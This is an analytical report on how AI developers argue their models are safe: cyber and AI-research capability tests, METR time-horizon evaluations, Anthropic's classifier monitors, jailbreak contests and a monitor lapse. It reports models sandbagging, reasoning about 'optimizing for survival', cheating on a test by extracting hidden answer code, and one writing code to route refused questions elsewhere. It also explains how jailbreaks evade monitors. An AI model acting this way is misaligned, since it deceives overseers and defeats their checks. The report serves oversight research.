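| Model | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range | CyScenarioBench | FrontierCyber | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Below the mark | 9 of 15 | – | – | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (winter 2025–26) | 87% | 8 of 15 | – | – | Below High |
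| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 90% | 12 of 15 | None solved | – | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | – | – | 6 of 10 | 34 of 226 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Retired | – | 9 of 10 | 86 of 226 | Critical |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored below the marks OpenAI set for CVE-Bench and the capture-the-flag exercises. In Irregular's tests, it solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, slightly fewer than the older GPT-5.

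That result was odd, because the model did much better than its predecessors on OpenAI's own tests. Part of the explanation may be that Irregular did not have time to make full use of compaction, a technique that lets the model condense its earlier work and continue past its usual memory limit. OpenAI credits compaction with much of the improvement. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating, but also asked the company to ensure that outside testers drew out its models' full ability.

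### The first High rating

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to reach all three marks. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave the same reason for caution as it had in biology: it had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability but could not rule it out.

The evidence separating this model from its predecessor was mixed. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test of consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap amounts to about three successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance.

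The Cyber Range results differed more. In one new success, GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how it functioned and used a flaw in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. But OpenAI counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, so a solved scenario is only weak evidence that the model can solve it reliably.

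Irregular's results alone would have given an outsider no reason to apply stronger protections to GPT-5.3-Codex than to GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% at evading detection. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 100%, 80% and 53%. The two models ran with different supporting software, which may account for the difference in scores.

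### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all agentic use of the model, including in training. By then, during tests, OpenAI's models had broken into real systems at Hugging Face and Anthropic's had broken into real websites in three incidents, so neither company could claim that its models were unable to attack a live target.

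Three weeks later, evidence from laboratory attacks on real software settled the matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how experts gave Astra source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and told it to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a build of the browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. It adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also took less than 12 hours to find a way from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system.

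These experiments avoid the main weakness of proxy tasks because they test something very close to the feared task. Ordinary benchmarks were harder to interpret, even for a model this strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, but on one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a version containing only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

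OpenAI chose the more cautious reading of its Critical threshold, though it could have argued that Astra was below it. The threshold refers to working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company's experts had tested two targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

A model that cannot hack cannot carry out cyberattacks, whether for a criminal or against its instructions. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks this ability, so it has to show both that its safeguards stop malicious users and that Astra will not attack systems on its own initiative, including during development. It released Astra to the public on 3 September, but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

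### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not have to decide whether the model had crossed one. A later version of the model succeeded in "Cooling Tower", the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, which gives some outside support for the decision. For Fable 5 in June, Anthropic relied on safeguards instead of limiting access.

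A company without a threshold avoids the kind of argument over wording that surrounded CB-2, and it can act before test results reach a set level. But outsiders then have no stated level of ability at which to expect the next restriction. Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. He understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice.

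### A score above the line and a survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic made a pure inability argument about AI research. It rated the risk as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work of large research teams. To leave a margin, Anthropic tested for a much easier capability, replacing one entry-level researcher.

One set of internal tests included scaled-down versions of projects from Anthropic's researchers. The tests' designer judged that a score of 0.6 would match an entry-level researcher, so a lower score could rule a model out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another internal set, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. Neither result could support the claim that the model was too weak.

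Anthropic relied instead on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and supporting software. None of them thought so. They reported that the model could not manage week-long tasks with unclear goals, lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities, and was poor at revising plans in light of new information.

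These people had used Opus 4.6 for the kind of work in question, so their opinions provide evidence that a benchmark score does not. Anthropic also deliberately included staff from infrastructure and maintenance as well as research. But the question was a weak way to rule out that level of capability, because all sixteen people would have answered no even if each saw a 40% chance of the model reaching it. They also worked for the same company and probably shared many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than sixteen independent judgements would be.

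The result was not quite unanimous either. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the risk report in May, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that one of the 16 never directly answered the question. METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the report to make this clear.

Anthropic had a reasonable defence for still calling the risk very low, because matching an entry-level researcher on well-defined tasks is far from replacing a whole research organisation. Opus 4.6 had come closer to the dangerous capability without reaching it. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests that a model was still short of that point. By April, it held the same conclusion about Mythos Preview with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of that model's system card. Progress had sped up beyond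 the previous trend, which Anthropic attributed to discoveries by its human researchers and not to automation.

### The August report and Model 2

By August 2026, Anthropic had revised the threshold to its present two parts: replacing all of the company's researchers, or doubling the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to follow but acceptable.

Anthropic also had a newer internal test of how far a model could substitute for its researchers, with a threshold of 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Model 2 was 22 points short, a wider margin than Opus 4.6 had in February. But Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview, so the test may not track general ability closely. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the research test, yet it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's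 broad index of capability, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. A model specialised for internal work could approach the threshold sooner than general benchmarks suggest.

The second part of the threshold is harder to test because nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI. Webull reports that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products, and that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In February, the median estimate in the staff survey was that Opus 4.6 had raised productivity by 100%, with answers from 30% to 700%. Research does not speed up in proportion to staff productivity, because projects also include time spent waiting for experiments to run. If that waiting takes half of a project's time, doubling the speed of the staff makes the whole project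 only a third faster.

Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but it raised its risk rating from very low to low. It was also less confident because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company saw signs that models were accelerating automated research and did not plan to release Model 2. Withholding a model from the public removes most of the danger from biological weapons as long as nobody steals the model, but the main concern with AI research is the developer's own use. An inability argument therefore has to cover Model 2 whether or not anyone outside the company can use it.

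OpenAI makes a similar argument with different tests. It defines High capability in AI self-improvement as equivalent to that of a strong mid-career research engineer. One of its tests consists of 41 real bugs that arose in internal experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), which OpenAI reports is below its threshold for High. The company had replaced two older tests, one because it was becoming saturated and the other because some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions.

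A model may also be able to sabotage research before it can automate that research. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to damage other models through further training. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, higher than both GPT-5.2, which scored 0.75, and human practitioners. According to OpenAI's account, Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in arguments "that rely primarily on inability". The tasks were short and did not show whether the model could avoid being caught. Apollo also found that the model sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on biology and chemistry questions, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Reports of sandbagging are rare for released models that were not trained to do it.

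### METR's argument from task length

METR made a more explicit inability argument in August 2025, when it assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* lists the three dangers METR considered: automated AI research, a model that copies itself and survives without human help, and sabotage. METR concluded that GPT-5 did not pose a catastrophic risk from any of these. It measured GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, using a 50% success rate instead of the AI Security Institute's 80%.

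METR extended the case to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, in an argument that OpenAI summarized. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and on the existing trend, further development was unlikely to raise it to 20 hours within six months. METR argued that even a 20-hour horizon would not be enough to count as automated research. A model would have to make researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise set off a rapid acceleration in AI, which METR considered much harder than a 20-hour task.

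Going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours takes almost three doublings, so the horizon would have had to double about every two months. Starting from the top of the range, doubling every three and a half months would have been enough. The argument therefore had some room for error, but less than the central estimate suggests.

It also depended on several assumptions:

- The trend would continue without a sudden jump.
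- Success on software tasks would not understate a model's usefulness in real research. METR had usually seen benchmarks overstate it.
- The model was not hiding its ability. For GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of this.
- OpenAI was not withholding anything important. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assurances that the company answered for this purpose.

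The last assumption is hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's later posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post did not change METR's conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

By June 2026, the time-horizon measurement central to the argument was no longer reliable. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

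| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Two are above the 20 hours it had used in November, and the interval around the third includes 20. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of others. That conclusion is plausible, but the reasoning is weaker than before because METR compared the model with existing ones instead of with a dangerous level of ability. It also relied on the trend even though the model's own result might have shown a break in it.

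METR has since broadened its work beyond tests of single models, though it continued those with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists periodic risk assessments and reviews of developers' own reports. One reason for the change, given in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, is that METR wants to know whether models are becoming better behaved or only better at avoiding detection. METR thinks a test before release cannot answer this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

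### Why the three fields produced different evidence

Astra's system card shows the contrast between hacking and biology. OpenAI rates the model Critical in cybersecurity because it saw Astra break into real software. In biology, OpenAI still treats Astra as High only as a precaution, more than a year after it first did so for ChatGPT agent. It says laboratory studies may change this. Experimenters can let a model attack a browser on an isolated computer and report the flaws to the browser's makers, but they cannot ask anyone to make a pandemic virus as a test.

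OpenAI's experiments ended the uncertainty about hacking only because Astra succeeded. If it had failed to break into the browser after 41 hours, it might still have succeeded with more time or against a different browser.

AI research should be the easiest field to test, since developers use their models for it every day, but the effect on a whole company is hard to measure. A developer could randomly choose some projects to be done without AI help, much as Active Site did with novices in the laboratory, but it would lose valuable work and would still have to estimate how gains on single projects add up across the company. Anthropic instead asked its staff about the effect, and they knew the work well but had no comparison group.

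Anthropic also treated an inconclusive result differently in AI research than in biology. In biology, it strengthened protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. When Opus 4.6 exceeded the rule-out line for AI research, Anthropic turned to other evidence and classified the model as below the threshold. The wide gap between an entry-level researcher and a whole research organisation partly justifies this. But stronger limits on automated research would probably also slow Anthropic's own work, which gives it a reason to prefer finding that the model is below the threshold, and the people it surveyed were doing that work.

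## Output monitors and the safety argument built on them

A developer that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous has to show that users cannot reach the model's dangerous abilities. Training the model to refuse does not achieve this, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its refusals. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore rely heavily on output monitors, such as Anthropic's classifier guards, to block dangerous content.

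### How the monitors work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic trained its first classifier guards. The developers start with written rules that list permitted and forbidden topics. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers on both kinds of topic. The developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, and train the classifiers on the whole collection. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

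The first system had one monitor for the user's request and another for the answer. After each token, the second monitor estimated the chance that the finished answer would be harmful and stopped the answer once the estimate passed a set limit.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only with the question. Anthropic's newer monitors therefore check the question and answer together.

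Reading everything this way is expensive, so the newest version works in two stages. A probe checks every exchange using signals inside the main model. This costs almost nothing, because the main model has already computed those signals. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second monitor's score

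The probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more attacks than either does alone.

The probe must score answers before they are finished, but its training examples are labeled only as whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so a single odd word does not stop an answer. In training, they give most weight to the passages the probe scores as most suspicious, so it can pass a harmless opening.

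OpenAI introduced its own layered protections for biology with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Its announcement, which *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reproduces, lists refusal training, always-on classifiers, "reasoning monitors" and procedures for acting against users. Cunningham and colleagues describe a design in which a fast classifier first checks whether content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only the content that does. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems also flag potentially unsafe requests for experts to review. In both companies' designs, a dangerous exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

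### Blocking rates, refusals and cost

The earliest figures are now mainly of historical interest. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that a model with monitors refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without them. The monitors added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four later versions. They paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

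| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitors for question and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One monitor reading both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer version certainly costs less, but its gain in robustness is less certain because the estimate depends on very few successful jailbreaks. At the first version's rate, testers would have found on average about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

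The newest version of the monitors blocks one exchange in 2,000, and most of those blocks are probably mistakes, since very few users want weapons. Biologists will still be blocked far more often than this rate suggests, because it includes users who never mention biology. In Anthropic's tests of May 2025, an update raised the rate of wrongful blocks on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%, though the monitors have changed since then.

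The same tests covered the monitors that Anthropic was preparing for Claude Opus 4. The monitors blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 attempts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked every prompt or answer from an internal trial about planning an attack, but only 72.3% of those from SecureBio's virology test. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the virology test because it leaves out the most hazardous material, and because a high blocking rate on its questions about everyday methods would inconvenience ordinary scientists.

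### Anthropic's safeguards argument

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required protections that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company did not think anyone could turn this into a reliable number. It interpreted the rule as a duty to identify the likeliest routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. Its safeguards report of May 2025 makes the following argument:

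1. A novice would need weeks or months to make a weapon, and would have to ask the model dozens of questions along the way.
2. The novice therefore needs a universal jailbreak, one way of prompting that works on most questions in the field, and it has to leave the answers accurate and detailed.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and most of them make the model's answers worse.
4. If one becomes public, Anthropic will notice and repair the weakness quickly.
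5. Other routes are unlikely to work, such as buying a secret jailbreak, misusing a trusted customer's account or stealing the model.

Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At that limit, someone working for two months would have 6 to 12 days of unrestricted help. A person who needed only one day of help could wait for a jailbreak to appear. If one were available on one day in ten, independently of other days, someone who checked daily would have a 96% chance of finding one within a month.

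### Whether one exchange is enough

Anthropic acknowledges this problem. In 2025 it "provisionally excluded" threats that do not involve weeks of contact with a model, and said it had no confident view of how likely they were. In one such threat, someone gets a complete plan in a single session and then carries it out alone.

Products that do more work per request make this easier. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes about ten hours of testing by two SecureBio virologists, who found that a user could "stack" background, experimental design, protocols and practical help into a single request more effectively than with earlier models. Anthropic's planning trial supports the same conclusion, since two days with Claude Opus 4 were enough to improve people's plans substantially.

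Mowshowitz adds that an attacker may lack only one or a few pieces of knowledge, in which case one good answer could remove the main obstacle. Anthropic replies that a single interaction is unlikely to yield much because models judge strategy poorly, but Mowshowitz points out that the missing piece may be a specific fact or technique.

The laboratory evidence supports Anthropic's view for true novices. Nearly all the novices in Active Site's trial failed the core tasks despite eight weeks with leading models. Seven other experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought its incorrect details could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Someone with a single day's access could not come back after a failed experiment to ask what went wrong.

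The first step of the argument is therefore fairly strong for someone who has never worked in a laboratory, but much weaker for a trained scientist stuck at one point. Anthropic says its monitors are also meant to block short exchanges, but that it is less confident about how much they reduce this risk.

### How hard jailbreaks are to find

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic held a public contest to break an earlier set of monitors for chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the monitors on the first of eight questions, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even with a method that had worked on seven questions, answering the eighth took at least three more hours of active effort.

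The contest showed that universal jailbreaks took a lot of work but were within reach of a skilled and patient person with 50 hours to spend. To get people who find them to report them, Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. In 2025 the top payment was $26,000, or $520 an hour for 50 hours' work. By February 2026 it had risen to $45,000, and more than 100 people were taking part each month.

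In the most recent published tests, testers from Anthropic's own programme spent about 1,736 hours on the newest monitors without finding a universal jailbreak. The one serious jailbreak they found took 30 hours. The evidence from outsiders is less reassuring. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that Britain's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, and he doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could achieve. Neither account gives a success rate for outsiders to compare with the figures in the table. Like a failed capability test, a failed search for jailbreaks gives only a lower limit on what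 attackers can do.

Anthropic also argues that jailbreaking usually makes a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested this by applying two jailbreaking methods to Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one method and to 32.3% with the other. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept about half of its advantage over guessing in the first case and about 15% in the second. The difference between the two methods suggests that attackers can look for ones that do less damage, as the researchers warn.

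In 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial to measure the effect on people. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus, and split them into three groups of eight. The first group had only the internet, the second had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The second group did significantly better than the other two. The third did no better than the first, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems.

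With eight people in each group, a trial like this would miss a fairly large benefit (one standard deviation) about half the time. This trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others weaken a model's abilities as much.

### Repairs and exemptions

In 2025, Anthropic had good reason to expect that it could repair monitors quickly. In one experiment, it had a language model write variations on the earlier half of a collection of attacks, then trained a new monitor on the results. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and testing another hour or two, although deploying a new monitor could take days.

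The production record was mixed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, which was better than it had forecast. Its contractors had also found none for sale in private forums, but the company acknowledged that they might not have gotten into the right ones. Bounty hunters and outside testers did find jailbreaks privately. Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, though the fixes took longer than it had hoped. It did not publish the repair times, so outsiders cannot tell how long each weakness stayed open.

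In 2025, Anthropic planned to have more powerful monitors search past conversations for jailbreaks that had got through. By February it had given this work a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. That left it more dependent on people reporting jailbreaks, and an attacker with a private jailbreak has no reason to report it.

Some customers use Claude without the classifier guards for legitimate work that requires it. In February 2026, one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and other exemptions covered a few hundred people. Users on the American government's classified networks were also exempt, and Anthropic set no limit on how many people with the right clearance could have access. Anthropic vets these customers, and since November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to named individuals instead of to everyone there.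 It expects to grant more exemptions over time. For exempt users, the safety case has to rely on the person not misusing the model and keeping their account secure, instead of on the classifiers.

### Eleven months without monitors

The largest failure that Anthropic has disclosed came from a setting meant for internal use, not from a jailbreak. The setting turned off the guards' blocking on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers, from May 2025, when the company first used the guards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, The Next Web reports, citing the August 2026 risk report. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody reviewing the logs could have noticed the failure.

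Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these contractors. Many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even the novices and small groups that the CB-1 threshold covers. Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. The contractors also outnumbered the exemptions under Anthropic's formal system by roughly five to one, not counting its government product.

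After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming by others. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 chosen at random from the 378 red-teaming conversations. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad purposes.

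This is fairly good evidence that no one was preparing a disaster, but the check was weakest for red-teaming, where a malicious contractor could most easily have hidden because dangerous questions are normal. Staff read only 30 of the 378. If they chose those 30 at random and all were harmless, as many as about 35 of the 378 could still have been harmful (at 95% confidence). The company was also reassured that most conversations were short, but that matters only if short conversations give little help to a malicious user.

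In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that a period without working monitors would be worse than one with a public universal jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be rare. It repeated this in February 2026, while the contractors' monitors were still off. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also now thinks other gaps of this kind are more likely to exist.

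In a second lapse affecting the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could access without biological monitors for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the access within 90 minutes. Mowshowitz says that if someone claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them. Bounties and blocking rates cannot detect that kind of failure, because they measure a monitor only when it is running.

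### What the monitors blocked and what they let through

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how the monitors handled the five cases of possible biological misuse that CNN reported. All five involved working scientists, and none involved the company's Mythos or Fable models.

In the first case, the monitors blocked every request for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's operator responded by using a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator presented it as a remedy for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back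 within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's research papers.

A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because they lack the safeguards that blocked the dangerous parts of the work on stronger models. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, the two models helped with data analysis, study design and writing. Anthropic judged the benefit to be limited and mostly clerical.

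The monitors let the other three cases through, largely by design. Anthropic had built its safeguards to stop novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential, but these cases involved experienced researchers studying new substances. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application about a relative of smallpox in about an hour, with the stated aim of weakening the virus. The other two concerned toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons.

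Nobody can reliably infer a scientist's intentions from a technical question, so a stricter monitor would also have blocked medical research. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Safety would then depend more on the exemptions that Anthropic already treats, in its safeguards argument, as a possible route for attackers.

The same disclosure describes a threat that the 2025 argument does not list, illicit distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on large numbers of Claude's answers. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to one such campaign by Alibaba. Anthropic's research found that distillation can transfer dangerous biological or hacking ability even when few of the answers concern those subjects, and that it does not transfer the safeguards. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's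 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities. A monitor that looks for weapons questions would not flag most of those transcripts.

### The inability claims that remain

Anthropic's safeguards argument still depends on several claims about what models cannot do. The clearest is its February 2026 claim that weaker models without classifier guards added little catastrophic risk "even if fully accessible" to an attacker. If that is wrong, the guards on the stronger models reduce risk much less, because a blocked user can switch to a weaker model, as the bird-flu researcher did.

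Anthropic's account of that case supports the claim, but the company was judging how much its own product had helped. The company's automated tests support the claim less well, because Haiku 4.5's score on a long virology task was too high to rule out dangerous ability. The claim also has to hold for other companies' models and open-weight models; otherwise, the first platform's method of sending refused questions elsewhere will work.

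A second inability claim covers jailbroken models. Anthropic expects most of them to answer poorly, but a more capable model may still be dangerous after losing part of its ability. If a jailbreak removes half of a model's advantage over guessing, a stronger successor could lose the same share and still outperform the original. Evidence like that from Opus 4 therefore needs to be collected again for each new generation.

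The third claim concerns subjects that the guards deliberately leave open. Letting the model help a scientist work on new toxins is acceptable only if it adds little to what the scientist could do without it. Anthropic says tests clearly supported this condition for its 2025 models, but it can no longer give the same assurance for current ones. Fable 5 therefore has broader restrictions on biology.

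### How the two arguments fail

Safeguards arguments replace some hard questions about a model with questions about the company that runs it.

| | Inability argument | Safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | The model could not cause unacceptable harm even without protections | People cannot get enough dangerous help past the protections |
| Evidence needed | Capability tests with strong elicitation, and trials with people | Attacks on the monitors, repair times, checks on exempt users, and proof that monitors cover all traffic |
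| Usual way to fail | A new model or a better method of elicitation reveals more ability | A jailbreak, an unmonitored route, a dishonest user, theft or copying |
| When it can fail | Mostly when models or the tools around them improve | On any day, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| Repair | Add safeguards or withdraw the model | Often possible within days, but not after theft or copying |

An important advantage of a safeguards argument is that the developer can improve the protections after a failure. If researchers discover that a model knows how to make a weapon, removing that knowledge is harder than patching a jailbreak. Monitors also expose attackers by catching their failed attempts, as happened with the grant application.

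The disadvantage is that good test results for a monitor go out of date much faster than results showing inability. If a well-tested model really lacks a dangerous ability, a wrong setting on a contractor's account doesn't change that, but a monitor that blocks 99.7% of known attacks gives no protection on a platform where it is switched off. To check a safeguards argument, an outside reviewer would need continuing access to logs, repair records and lists of exempt users, most of which only the developer can see. Even with that access, the reviewer would have missed the contractor lapse without also asking which traffic never reached the logs.

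## What company policies and laws ask when danger cannot be ruled out

When tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Doubt leads to stronger protections if the developer must show that the model is below a threshold, but to release if someone must show that the model is above it. Anthropic's written policy put the burden on the company until February 2026, when a rewrite removed the rule that doubt automatically led to stronger protections.

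### Anthropic's old duty to rule danger out

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required tests to leave a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the threshold. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In the policy's update log, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one.

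Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force when the company released Claude Opus 4, divides that case into four parts:

- Threat models: the company has found the likeliest routes to catastrophe and left out none that carries substantial risk.
- Tests: the results are strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and a faulty test does not explain them.
- Elicitation: researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's cannot get useful results, even from a version without safety training.
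- Forecast: the company has informally estimated how much scores could rise before the next full round of tests.

This is close to the six-premise inability argument of Clymer and colleagues. If any part failed, the company had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant adding ASL-3 protections and then making the same kind of case for the next threshold up. A footnote predicted a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk. The decision on Opus 4 therefore followed the policy as written.

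Under the policy, if Anthropic could not put in place either the required safeguards or equivalent interim measures, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete its parameters. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until security was good enough. Doubt about whether a model was dangerous could in principle have been enough to trigger these steps, though Anthropic expected to need them rarely.

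### What version 3 changed

In a post explaining the February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) placed biology in a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low but could not support one that it was high either. The old rule had worked inside the company, where doubt was enough to justify better protections. It had worked badly for persuading governments and competitors, who wanted firmer evidence of danger.

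Anthropic also doubted it could meet the stricter requirements it would face at higher capability levels. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". And it complained that politics had turned against regulation.

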